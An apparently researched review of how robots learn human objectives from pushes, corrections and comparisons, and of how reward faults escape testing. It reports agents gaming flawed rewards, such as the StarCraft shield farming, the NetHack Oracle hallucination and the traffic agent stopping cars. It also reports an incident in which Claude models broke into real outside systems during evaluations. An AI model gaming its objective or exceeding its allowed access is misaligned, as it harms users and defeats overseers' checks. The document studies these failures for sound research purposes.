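The comparison and the push favour the same path, but the push is weaker evidence. A user who cared about the laptop might have pushed right instead, so a push to the left was less predictable. Jeon and colleagues note that researchers have also interpreted corrections more simply, as a comparison between the robot's path and the improved one. That reading would return the posterior to 45 percent. The robot's conclusion therefore depends on which options it assumes the user had, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can make it infer the wrong reward.

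A user might also switch the arm off because she no longer wants coffee. Delivery then has a value of 0 to her, and she would switch the arm off 97 percent of the time even if she didn't care about the laptop. If the robot considers only the two rewards in the table, it will take her change of mind as evidence about laptops. The comparison doesn't have this problem, because both paths deliver the coffee and its value cancels out.

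#### Words, traces and written rewards

The same method applies to many other acts. Spoken instructions work like the remark about the apples. A robot told "Do not go into the water" shouldn't just stand still, because a user who wanted that would have said so. Experiments suggest that people reward or punish a robot by comparing what it did with what they expected, so Jeon and colleagues treat a punishment as pointing to the path the person expected to see. The state of a room can also be evidence of what people want. If a carpet is spotless although the shortest way across the room runs over it, people have probably been avoiding it, and the robot should too.

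Inverse reward design is a special case where the act is the designer's choice of a written reward. A robot can start with the designer's reward as evidence, then add the user's pushes and comparisons by multiplying the probabilities. This calculation doesn't give the user priority over the designer. Someone who wants the user to decide has to add that priority, for instance by giving the user's acts a higher β or by ignoring the designer's reward once it conflicts with the user's acts.

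The robot can also choose what kind of feedback to request. In the environments Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations gave the most information early on, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. They add that a user's choice of feedback also gives the robot information, since someone who hits the off switch has decided against a gentle push.

Robots have trouble learning from several kinds of feedback in real time. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) observes that methods for combining them need either prior information about the tasks a person might have in mind or a round of reinforcement learning to find the best path. Both requirements are awkward to meet while a person is holding the robot's arm.

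### Learning from a push

Robot arms that work near people usually give way when pushed, like a spring, and return to their planned path when the person lets go. Engineers call this impedance control. It makes contact safer, but the robot learns nothing from the push, so a user who wants the robot to keep a cup away from her laptop has to hold the arm away every time.

Losey and colleagues keep the springy response and add learning. While the arm is moving, the robot repeats four steps:

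1. It plans the best path from start to goal under its current weights, and follows it.
2. When the user pushes, it works out the path she seems to want. It moves the pushed point in the direction of the force and bends the rest of the path smoothly to match, keeping both ends where they were.
3. It measures the features of the bent path and the planned path, and changes its weights according to the difference.
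4. It plans a new path under the new weights.

The second step matters because a push acts on only one point. If the robot moved that point and left the others alone, the result would be a path with a spike in it, which nobody wants. The third step uses the rule

new weight = old weight + α × (feature on bent path − feature on planned path)

where α, the learning rate, sets how far one push can move a weight.

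Suppose the coffee robot measures how far the cup travels above a laptop but gives this feature a weight of zero. The planned path runs above the laptop for 0.4 metres. The user's push bends the path around the laptop, so the feature falls from 0.4 to 0. With α = 1.5, the new weight is 0 + 1.5 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.6. The weights on length and tilt stay fixed.

| Pushes so far | Laptop weight | Straight path | Detour | Robot plans |
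| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −1.20 | −1.60 | Straight path |
| 1 | −0.6 | −1.44 | −1.60 | Straight path |
| 2 | −1.2 | −1.68 | −1.60 | Detour |

The robot learns from the first push, but not enough to change its plan, so the arm pulls back towards the laptop. The user feels the pull and pushes again, and this time the robot switches to the detour. With α = 3, the robot would have switched after a single push, even if that push was an accidental bump.

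The rule comes from Bayesian updating with several shortcuts. The robot assumes the user prefers the bent path to the planned one. It then looks for the weights that maximise the bent path's advantage over the planned one, minus a penalty for moving far from the starting weights. For one push and one weight w, it maximises −0.4w − w²/(2α), which peaks at w = −0.4α, or −0.6 in the example.

The main shortcut is to keep only the robot's single best guess at the weights instead of a full posterior. In a simulation small enough to calculate the posterior, Losey and colleagues found that the shortcut raised regret only slightly, from 0.55 to 0.62. But a robot with only one guess has no measure of its uncertainty, so it can't plan for the worst case the way a robot using inverse reward design can.

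The robot replans from the original starting point even in the middle of a task, so that the user can feel its planned path. If it replanned from wherever she had pushed it, the arm would never resist, and she couldn't tell whether the path still crossed the laptop.

The robot learns a weight and not just a new path, so one correction can carry over to other parts of the task. A robot that has learned to keep a cup low over one table will also keep it low over the next. In a simulation of the laptop task, a robot that only bent its path needed the person to keep correcting it along the way, while one that also updated its weights avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections.

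### Changing one weight at a time

A user who pushes an arm with seven joints rarely changes only what she wants to change. She may tip the cup while steering it round the laptop.

Suppose a robot starts with no weight on either laptops or tilt, and measures both on a scale from 0 to 1. The user's push lowers the laptop feature by 0.4 and accidentally raises tilt by 0.2. If the robot updates every weight with α = 1.5, the laptop weight becomes −0.6 and the tilt weight becomes +0.3. The robot now avoids laptops but is also rewarded for tilting the cup, so the user has to use her next push to correct the tilt weight.

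Losey and colleagues address this by assuming that each push is meant to correct only one feature. The robot updates the weight of the feature that changed most, here the laptop, and leaves the tilt weight at zero. The user can still teach the robot about tilt with a later push.

They tested this with a simulated person who wanted the cup lower but also tended to pull it towards her body. On average, she had to correct the robot in 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight, and in 3.56 when it updated only one. With a simulated person who pushed perfectly, the two methods behaved identically.

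The rule fails when the accidental tilt is larger than the intended change, because the robot then updates the tilt weight and ignores the laptop. Which change counts as larger also depends on how the designer scaled the features, so she still has some influence over how the robot interprets the user's pushes.

### Two studies with real people

Losey and colleagues ran two user studies with a seven-jointed arm. In the first, 10 people with technical backgrounds from the University of California, Berkeley, corrected the arm as it carried a cup. In one task it failed to keep the cup upright, in another it carried the cup too high, and in the third it moved the cup over a laptop. Each person did every task twice with a robot that learned from pushes and twice with one that only gave way and sprang back.

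The learning robot needed significantly less force and less time in contact with the person. Its paths also came significantly closer to the desired behaviour. Participants then rated both robots on a seven-point scale, where higher is better.

| Rating | Robot that springs back | Robot that learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
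| Worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| Did not surprise me | 3.10 | 3.70 |

The first three differences are large, but the comparison made them likely, because a robot that cannot learn was bound to score badly on whether it had learned. The results for force, time and cost are more informative because they show that people with no experience of this arm could teach it within a 15-second movement.

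The last two rows, which measure predictability, show no significant difference. One participant said that after a hard push the robot would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode" and then behave correctly. This is a problem for the third position because a user who can't tell what the robot has learned from her can't easily check that it has learned the right thing. She may discover a mistake only when the robot applies the lesson somewhere else.

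In the second study, 12 people compared a robot that updated one weight at a time with one that updated all of them. In the harder task, where both the cup's height and its angle were wrong, updating one weight at a time brought the final weights closer to the correct ones. In the easier task, where only the height was wrong, the robot that updated one weight at a time was better at leaving the angle alone but learned the right height less accurately.

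In both tasks, updating one weight at a time led to fewer changes in the wrong direction, and participants noticed that they had less to undo. But corrections took no less time or force, and participants did not feel more successful. Losey and colleagues suspect that the method helps more as the lesson becomes more complicated, but they tested only two tasks, so this remains a guess.

#### The experimenters chose the goal

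In both studies, the researchers decided what the robot should do. Before each task, they showed participants the robot's original path and the desired one, then asked them to correct the robot to match. In the laptop task, participants didn't have to notice the laptop or decide whether it mattered.

The researchers had a good reason for this. Participants might have wanted different things, and the researchers had no way to know each person's correct weights. To measure success, they had to remove the variation between people that the third premise relies on. The studies therefore give encouraging evidence that people can convey a goal through pushes, but they don't test whether people would notice an omission by themselves, which the second premise requires.

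The researchers also gave the robot every feature it needed, either two or three, and in the second study they told participants which features it knew about. A robot without a laptop feature would have had no corresponding weight to change, however hard the user pushed.

More recent studies mostly assign the goal too. In the user study for *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, five novices saw a simulated arm's current path next to a goal path and corrected the arm in words. The researchers had computed the goal path from the reward they wanted the arm to learn. *CRED* (2026) asked 25 people to choose between pairs of paths, but its instructions defined the right answer, for example by stating that the robot could cross grass but might use more energy there.

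Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, study when people step in, which is closer to the question of noticing. Their method extracts two kinds of comparison from each of 876 corrections made by 120 people. The first assumes that the person prefers the corrected path to what the robot had planned to do next, and the second that the person thought the robot's behaviour was getting worse just before the correction. The first kind was particularly good for working out the person's goal, and the second for predicting when someone would step in. Using both worked well for each purpose, even for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

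So the timing of a correction carries information that Losey and colleagues' method doesn't use. Wang and Fitzgerald also note that people's decisions to step in don't always match whether the robot is succeeding or failing, so a robot that treated every lack of correction as approval would sometimes be wrong.

### When one push undoes another

A user may need several pushes to show a robot her goal, and any one of them may be misleading on its own. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) describe two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table. The user can push only one arm at a time. When she pushes the first arm towards the correct side, it moves closer to the other and squeezes the bag. She then pushes the second arm in the same direction, and the bag recovers its shape.

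A robot that interprets each push separately will conclude from the first one that the user doesn't mind a squeezed bag. Learning only from the final path, after she has finished pushing, avoids that mistake, but then the robot learns nothing during the task. The final path may also be flawed throughout, because she couldn't fix everything at once.

Li and colleagues score the whole sequence instead. For each candidate reward, they add up the reward of the path after every push, weighting earlier pushes differently from later ones, and subtract a penalty for the user's effort. They compare this total with the best total possible under that reward with the same number of pushes. Even a user who hates squeezed bags has to squeeze this one briefly, because she can move only one arm at a time. Her sequence therefore scores close to the best possible under a reward that penalises squeezing, so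 the robot doesn't treat the squeeze as evidence against that reward.

Finding the best sequence takes too long to do while someone is pushing, so the robot calculates it beforehand for a sample of candidate rewards and looks up the answers during the task.

Nine people tried this with two real robot arms, correcting them in five episodes each. The robot had to identify the right reward from three candidates.

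| How the robot reads the pushes | Correct reward identified |
| --- | --- |
| As a sequence | 82% |
| Final path only | 53% |
| Each push separately | 31% |

Reading each push separately was no better than guessing, which would have been right a third of the time. This is a reason for caution about Losey and colleagues' method, which also treats pushes as separate, though their tasks involved a single arm. Fifteen other people corrected simulated robots in a web browser. With one robot, the final path was about as informative as the sequence of corrections, and the sequence was clearly more informative only with two robots.

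The researchers again told participants what to want. Picking one of three rewards is also much easier than searching all possible weights for the right ones.

### What users can set in 2026

Home robots on sale give their owners a different kind of control. The robotics company 1X announced its humanoid robot NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), in *NEO Home Robot*, say owners can give it a list of chores and a time to do them, or ask for a chore on the spot by voice or with a button. Its memory lets it recall earlier conversations and adapt its responses. According to 1X's product page, also titled *NEO Home Robot*, owners can manage the schedule and monitor the robot through an app, or steer it themselves with a virtual-reality headset. They can also keep it out of parts of the home, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses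 Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*.

The owner can book a 1X employee to guide NEO remotely through a chore it hasn't learned. Fortune (2026) reported that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in a test run with a newspaper journalist. 1X planned to reach its first private customers in the United States by the end of 2026, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO*.

An owner can therefore decide which chores NEO does, when it does them and where it may go. But the controls that 1X advertises do not let the owner say how much a laptop matters compared with a shorter path, or teach the robot that trade-off by pushing its arm. The way NEO learns is closer to the first position than to the third, because it learns largely through the company, whose employees guide it through new chores and whose software updates add abilities.

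The Decoder's *Figure AI claims its Figure 03 robot can wash dishes, clean floors* reports that users of Figure 03, a rival humanoid, also assign tasks and ask questions by voice. Its maker, Figure, says it wants the robot to "learn directly from people", but this states an aim without listing any settings.

Scheduled chores also weaken the second premise. 1X invites owners to schedule housework and come back to a cleaner home. An owner who is out when the robot carries the cup over the laptop learns of the omission from the damage, just as the manufacturer would.

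#### Assistive robots in the laboratory

Research systems give users more influence, though still mostly over which task the robot does. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that remembers lasting preferences from conversation. For example, if a user has said she is vegetarian and later asks for food, the robot looks under a cover for a carrot and changes its plan if it finds meat. The system keeps temporary requests out of her profile, and it replaces or deletes an entry when she revises or withdraws that preference.

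These preferences guide the choice of subtasks but do not alter the pretrained model that turns each subtask into movements. A separate safety shield predicts where the gripper and the object it carries will go, and blocks movements that would bring either too close to an obstacle. In tests, the full system reduced the share of episodes with safety violations from 52.6 to 6.1 percent.

The shield would stop the robot from knocking a cup into a laptop. But it measures distance to a collision, not the risk of a spill, so it could let a full cup pass well above the keyboard. The user could tell the robot never to carry drinks over her laptop, and the robot could store that as a preference. The arm would then go around the laptop only if the planner passed the preference on and the pretrained model followed it.

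*PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) addresses requests that are too vague to carry out. The robot watches which tasks a person does alone and which she asks for help with, and estimates how much walking, lifting or remembering each task takes. When a university receptionist says "assist the student", the robot suggests escorting the student to the washroom, because the receptionist has tended to ask for help with tasks that involve walking.

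The robot gives each possible task one score for how well it fits the situation and another for how likely this user is to want help with it, then multiplies the two. A task with scores of 0.8 and 0.5 gets 0.40, so it ranks below one with scores of 0.6 and 0.9, which gets 0.54. The user makes the final choice from the robot's suggestions. The robot learns only from recent days, so it can adapt if the user injures her back and starts asking for help with lifting.

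This resembles reward-rational choice, since the person can either do a task or ask for help, and the choice reveals something about what they want. It is also consistent with the third premise, because the robot learns a separate model for each user and keeps revising it. But the robot learns only which jobs to take on. Once the user accepts a suggestion, a task planner decides how to carry it out, so a user who asks for coffee still hasn't told the robot how to treat the laptop.

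## Can designers find what is missing before the robot is deployed?

The evidence only partly supports designers who argue against user control on the grounds that good testing finds most omissions before deployment. Loopholes in situations the designers have already built tend to be found during training, because the learning agent exploits them. The evidence is much weaker for situations nobody built, and even experts often miss faults that a fuller test would have caught.

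### When the fault appeared

Researchers have recorded many cases of agents exploiting a faulty reward. Sorting them by when someone noticed the problem helps show how well testing works. Four of the cases below come from Dharna and colleagues, and the humanoid case comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) cites the last case as a fault in a deployed system.

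| Case | What earned reward | When someone noticed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoastRunners boat race | Hitting targets along the course | During training |
| StarCraft II battles | Damaging enemy units or their shields | During training |
| NetHack, high scores | Killing monsters, collecting gold, going deeper | During a 2021 competition |
| NetHack, search for the Oracle | Standing next to anything that looked like the Oracle | In a 2024 study, after earlier methods had missed it |
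| Simulated humanoid, walking and crawling | The right posture combined with forward speed | In 2026, two years after publication |
| YouTube recommendations | Time spent watching | After deployment |

The first two cases support testing. The CoastRunners researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race until they trained an agent and found otherwise. In StarCraft II, a strategy game in which some enemy units can regenerate their shields, agents rewarded for damage learned to let enemies recover. Suppose an enemy has 100 hit points and a 50-point shield. Destroying it outright earns 150 points, but an agent that strips the shield and lets it recover can earn another 50 each time, without limit.

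NetHack is a game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and bring it back. Agents almost never manage this, so researchers usually train them on the game's score. In the 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

In these three cases, the agent exploited only what was already in the training environment: the lagoon, the shields and the monsters. An agent that keeps trying new ways to raise its score is good at finding such loopholes, but it can't find what the simulator leaves out, as with the missing laptop.

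Someone also has to watch what the agent does. In another early StarCraft experiment, the researchers saw rewards rising and thought their agents were learning to fight. The agents had left the area that the training program controlled, and the game's built-in computer player had taken over and fought for them. The researchers discovered this only when they watched the agents.

The table is a poor guide to how many faults escape testing because Dharna and colleagues mostly gathered surprises from research projects. An agent that plays StarCraft in a laboratory, for example, has no users who could find a fault later. Marklund and colleagues note that recorded exploits have typically been unintended but benign. Of the six cases, only YouTube's system served the public, and its emphasis on watch time reduced users' satisfaction, according to Pan and colleagues. The Oracle and humanoid rewards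 were public only in that other researchers could use them, but they show that a published reward can contain a loophole for years before anyone reports it.

### Nineteen papers on driving

Designers can find some faults in a reward function without training anything. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents eight checks for reward functions and applies them to 19 published papers on cars that learn to drive, examining ten in detail.

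Designers can check a reward function by comparing its scores for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten papers gave enough detail to calculate both scores, and in seven of those nine the crash scored higher.

Designers can also check how much risk a reward allows by finding the mix of safe trips and crashes that scores the same as staying parked. The driving reward from an earlier section gives 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, so five safe trips cancel out one crash. If a full trip is 10 kilometres and the crash happens halfway, the car covers 55 kilometres per crash, and any car that crashes less often than that scores better than a parked one. To demand a million kilometres per crash, the designer would have to raise the penalty from 50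 points to about a million.

Knox and colleagues roughly estimated that none of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that of a drunk American 16- or 17-year-old. Under the strictest one, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers would still have been acceptable. Real safety standards apply to all but one of the nine, which came from a racing video game.

Anyone who designs a driving reward knows that crashes matter. The fault was in the numbers, and a few lines of arithmetic could have revealed it. A further check, for missing attributes, is weaker. The designer asks whether the reward covers everything people care about, such as passenger comfort, but she can only check for the attributes she thinks of. Knox and colleagues treat a failure on this check as a warning, whereas a reward that scores a crash above a parked car is definitely flawed.

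Knox and colleagues also asked how the rewards were designed, and all eight author teams that described their process had used trial and error. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the papers and suggest that trial and error removes them. But they suspect it also fits the reward to the situations the designer happened to test, with unknown effects in others. They also suspect that designers train the final agent for longer than the agents they watched while adjusting the reward, so the final agent may be more skilled than any the designers checked.

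These were research prototypes, and a company about to sell cars would presumably check more. The review is better evidence that people skip simple checks than that the checks don't work.

### Thirty experts and a small grid

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched people design rewards. The 30 participants, mostly doctoral students at four American research universities, had all studied or used reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to train an agent on a version of Singh and colleagues' hungry and thirsty creature task. The aim was to keep the creature fed for as many of 200 steps as possible, and it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty.

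The reward consisted of just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Food and water stood in different corners of the grid, so there were 12 possible layouts, and the experts knew that their reward had to work in all of them. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right behaviour. Only 14 did when food and water were as far apart as possible, so 53 percent of the experts had submitted a reward that failed to describe the task.

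One participant's reward function gave 1 point per step for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and −0.05 for being both. The creature becomes thirsty on about 1 step in 10, so it can eat for roughly 10 steps per trip to the food. A rough calculation shows where this reward fails.

| Distance from water to food | Steps per round trip | Average reward if it goes to eat | Reward if it stays at the water |
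| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 steps | 16 | 0.71 per step | 0.50 per step |
| 9 steps | 28 | 0.50 per step | 0.50 per step |

The figures for eating hold only if the creature never becomes thirsty on the way to the food. Over 9 steps it usually does become thirsty and has to turn back, so it earns more reward by staying at the water and going hungry. The designer could have tested the reward on the easy layout many times without seeing this fault.

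Part of the problem was how the experts thought about reward. Most (83 percent) ranked the four conditions from best to worst and assigned numbers to match. Only 30 percent mentioned that an agent adds up reward over time, which can lead it to stay in a mildly good condition forever. Nearly all (97 percent) added incentives beyond the measure of success, although every available algorithm could have learned from that measure alone.

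Participants also sometimes discarded good rewards. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard learning algorithms. One participant discarded a reward that scored about 138,000 with one algorithm and submitted one that scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well an agent learned from each, then changed how heavily the agent discounted later rewards and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07. A company that changes its robots' learning algorithm therefore can't assume that the old reward will still work.

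The study is small and covers one toy task. Participants had an hour, while a professional might have months. But they knew exactly what counted as success, and four numbers were enough to express it. Designers of household robots rarely have either advantage. Booth and colleagues also found every invalid reward by solving the task in each layout. This supports tools such as He and Dragan's, although the grid had only 12 layouts and nobody can list every object people might leave on a table.

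Booth and colleagues also conducted the survey on trial and error that Ma and colleagues cite. Only 24 people took part, and they answered questions about their most recent reward function.

### Faults that only a better agent finds

A faulty reward can pass a test because the agent isn't yet good enough to exploit it. Pan and colleagues studied this in 2022 by writing nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game). They varied the agent's capability, mainly by changing the size of its neural network. In the five cases of hacking that Skalse and colleagues cite, more capable agents earned less true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden.

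In one traffic task, the true aim was short journeys but the proxy was average speed. Suppose nine cars are on a motorway and a tenth wants to join from a slip road. If it merges, everyone slows down a little and all ten average 22 metres per second. If it stops on the slip road, the other nine keep moving at 25, and the average across all ten is 22.5. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop the car, which raised the average speed and meant that its passengers never arrived. A designer who had tested only small networks would have seen sensible driving and had no warning of this failure.

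Missing or substituted features seem to be more dangerous than badly chosen weights, although nine cases are too few to establish a rule. Four of the proxies measured the right things but weighted them wrongly, and only one of these led to worse results as agents improved. The other five measured something different from the true aim, or measured it in only part of the road network, and four of these led to worse results.

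Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically, by measuring how much each policy's actions differed from those of a policy that people had already approved. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one, so guessing would score 50 percent. Each of the three detectors they reported scored below 60 percent on at least one of five tasks, though all did well on others.

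These networks were tiny by current standards, and one of the approved policies had a single layer of four units. Later work has found the same effect in much more capable systems, including the NetHack agent that looked for the Oracle, a character several levels down. Researchers guided the agent's learning with a language model's judgements of what counts as progress, and it succeeded in an unprecedented 40 percent of attempts. They then found that it never left the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mould, which made it hallucinate, so every monster kept changing its appearance. Eventually one looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success accepted it. The researchers suspect that better exploration led their agent to a rare part of the game that earlier agents had never reached.

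Greater skill doesn't always make an agent more likely to exploit a flawed reward. An agent trained to play Minecraft from videos of human players found a glitch that made an item appear in its inventory without being crafted, which was enough to earn the reward. Another version, trained on the first minutes of human games, did not exploit the glitch. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers explained that this version was already better at gathering materials and making tools. Only real tools lead to larger rewards later. A skilled agent has less incentive to use a glitch when playing properly earns more reward, but a designer would need to know that this holds throughout the game.

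A test result applies only to the robot the manufacturer tested. If the company later installs a better planner, it has to test the same reward again.

### Language models as designers

Language models can now write and revise rewards much faster than people, as in Eureka, so they may also find more faults. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, gives the most thorough comparison so far, testing six published methods (Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, R*, CARD and Lee and colleagues' reward design agent) on 21 simulated tasks. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Every method except CARD ran for five rounds, with eight candidate rewards per round and a robot trained on each. CARD had far fewer candidates.

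REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and combines parts of the good ones, did best on every set of tasks except the humanoid ones, where Lee and colleagues' method led. Otherwise the methods were surprisingly similar. The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices on nine of the tasks, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the robot's policy that scored highest on its own reward during training
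- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- ranking rewards by whether the robot succeeded at the task
- letting the language model see the last four turns of its work

They also tried 24 configurations based on Lee and colleagues' method. The best one added five simple choices to that method, including the first in the list above. Its version that ranked candidates by the reward supplied with each task came first overall, and the one that used only a vision-language model's ratings of video came second.

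Extra rounds brought diminishing returns. The researchers think later rounds mostly adjust the weights of existing terms. On the ten tabletop tasks, they also measured the distance between each method's best reward and the one supplied with the task. Across 40 combinations of method and task, this distance shrank significantly in one and grew in ten. A search that mainly adjusts weights is unlikely to add a term for something nobody has mentioned.

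#### What the human raters saw

High scores are useful only if they reflect what people want. Two of the researchers therefore watched 257 video clips without knowing which method had produced them. They rated how fully the robot completed the task and, for most clips, how natural its behaviour looked. The table shows how closely their completion ratings matched the benchmark's scores. A value of 1 means the rankings were the same, and 0 means they were unrelated.

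| Tasks | Example | Match with human ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tabletop arm | Open a drawer | 0.78 |
| Simple simulated bodies | Hop forwards | 0.57 |
| Care robot | Scratch a patient's itch | 0.36 |
| Humanoid | Walk or crawl | 0.26 |

The estimates for the last two groups are imprecise. For the care tasks, the plausible range runs from 0 to 0.76.

Of 67 humanoid policies trained to walk or crawl, 9 earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's reward. The robots flailed forward, and the raters judged all 9 policies unnatural. To check that the learning algorithm wasn't to blame, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, which hopped while facing backwards or rocked in place. These earned comparable reward, so the reward itself was at fault.

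In one care task, a robot scored well for scratching a simulated patient's arm. At one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms, which would cause severe pain. The task's reward included terms for contact force, but they did not prevent this. The same policy scored poorly on a separate reward based on human preferences.

Only two people rated the clips, and both co-wrote the study. They agreed well about completion but only moderately about naturalness, and a larger panel might rate many clips differently. The humanoids would probably still score poorly on naturalness, because 70 of their 73 ratings were the lowest possible. The backward hopping and the force of 3 kilonewtons also don't depend on anyone's taste.

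Video was also a weak test because it doesn't show contact force, and in some clips the camera angle hid the outcome. The vision-language model scored those clips anyway until a person noticed. On the most successful policies, the model's ratings differed from the benchmark's scores by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. Muslimani and colleagues warn that their own measure of how well a reward matches a person's preferences can also mislead the designer if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

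The researchers found a dangerous scratching policy in simulation, before it touched anyone, which also counts in favour of testing. But they found it using measurements beyond the score the policy had learned to maximise, and someone had to think of making those measurements.

### Fixing each fault as it appears

A test can also rest on a false assumption about its own setup. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. Anthropic's earlier tests had never combined mixed signals about whether a system was real with a task that could not be solved within its set limits. The comparison with household robots is only partial, because the failures happened during evaluations,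 not in deployment, and Anthropic attributes them to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models rather than to a missing term in a written reward.

Designers can fix most of these faults once they know about them. The StarCraft researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in player no longer took over. If a reward function scores a crash above staying parked, designers can increase the penalty for crashing, and if it permits crushing force, they can set a stricter limit. A software update can then deliver the fix to every customer, whereas a user who teaches her robot to avoid laptops improves only her own robot.

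Fixing one fault doesn't show how many are left. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiding team first won by running away across an endless floor. The researchers added walls and a penalty for leaving the play area. Later the seekers learned to ride on boxes to get over the hiders' shelters, and the hiders learned to push ramps through the new walls. Dharna and colleagues advise designers to distrust a new objective even after extensive testing.

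If a robot causes no harm in 3,000 randomly chosen kitchens, the designer can be 95 percent confident that it would cause harm in fewer than about 1 kitchen in 1,000. If 100,000 robots are sold, up to about 100 households could still be harmed. This estimate holds only if the test kitchens resemble the customers' kitchens.

To settle the question, researchers would need to know how many faults in a reward testing had caught, and how often people first discovered one after deployment, per robot and per hour of use. None of the studies above measured this. California's reporting rules for self-driving cars are a partial model. Knox and colleagues describe how companies there must report collisions and each time a car hands over control or a safety driver takes it. But a count of collisions doesn't show whether the cause was a missing term in the reward, a faulty sensor or a badly trained policy.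 Makers of home robots would also have to record the cause of each failure and whether the situation had appeared in their tests. If these records showed that new omissions became rare after the first few months, a reward that only designers revise would look much safer. If omissions kept appearing at a steady rate in different homes, designers would be relying on their customers to find them.

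## Can a robot tell that its objective lacks something?

If customers find the omissions, their robots have to recognise when a push concerns something the reward leaves out. A robot that treats its written reward as evidence needs the same ability, because it is cautious only about things its prior covers. The usual methods of learning from people don't provide this ability. They choose whichever of the rewards the robot can consider best explains the person's behaviour, even when none of them explains it well.

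### Confident and wrong

Suppose the coffee robot measures the cup's height and tilt but has no feature for laptops. It considers three rewards equally likely: the user wants the cup high, wants it low, or only wants it level. The cup is heading for her laptop, so she pushes the arm left. The push also happens to lift the cup by 5 centimetres and tip it by 5 degrees.

The robot compares the pushed path with its planned path. Each centimetre of height adds 0.1 points for someone who wants the cup high and subtracts 0.1 points for someone who wants it low. Each degree of tilt subtracts 0.1 points for someone who wants it level. The results below use β = 5.

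| What the user might want | Gain from the push | Chance of the push | Posterior after one push | Posterior after two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High cup | +0.5 | 92% | 86% | 99% |
| Low cup | −0.5 | 8% | 7% | Under 1% |
| Level cup | −0.5 | 8% | 7% | Under 1% |

After two pushes, the robot is 99 percent sure that the user wants the cup high. It raises the cup but still carries it over the laptop, so any spilled coffee would fall further.

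This robot kept a full posterior, but that did not help, because posterior probabilities always add up to 100 percent and so show only how each candidate compares with the others. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, observed that methods of this kind infer which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is. Worst-case planning wouldn't protect the laptop either, since the robot would only become cautious about heights.

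The same thing happens on real robot arms. In one example from Bobu and colleagues' 2020 paper, the robot's objective had only one feature, the cup's distance from the table, and a person kept turning the cup upright. The robot interpreted each correction as being about that distance, so it kept raising and lowering the feature's weight and followed a wobbling path.

### Measuring the fit

To solve this, the robot can estimate how well any of its candidate rewards explains what the person did. Bobu and colleagues let the robot infer β along with the weights, instead of setting it in advance, and call the result situational confidence. When no candidate explains a person's behaviour, the behaviour looks random, and a low β fits it best.

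Suppose a user demonstrates one of four possible paths. Under every reward the robot can consider, her path scores 1 point less than the best path and the same as the other two. If β were 5, she would choose it less than 1 percent of the time. If β were close to 0, she would choose it about 25 percent of the time, so the demonstration is strong evidence for a low β. If some candidate reward had scored her path 1 point above the other three, she would have chosen it about 98 percent of the time at a β of 5, and the robot would have become more confident.

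With demonstrations, the robot can do this calculation afterwards. In the 2020 experiments it considered 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and compared each demonstration with 1,500 sampled trajectories. That is too slow while someone is pushing the arm, so for corrections the robot uses a shortcut. It asks how efficient the push was:

estimated β = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)]

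u is the person's actual push, and u\* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's feature by the same amount. The double bars mean the size of a push, k is the number of directions she can push in, and λ measures how much she minds the effort.

Suppose the user pushes with a force of 10 newtons to the left and 3 upwards, with k = 2 and λ = 1. If she had wanted only to raise the cup, 3 newtons upwards would have been enough. The squared sizes are 109 and 9, so the estimated β is 2/200, or 0.01. Someone who really wanted the cup higher might push with 3 newtons upwards and 1 sideways. The squared sizes would then be 10 and 9, and the estimated β would be 1. (The real method uses the twisting forces at the arm's seven joints and makes a separate estimate for each feature.)

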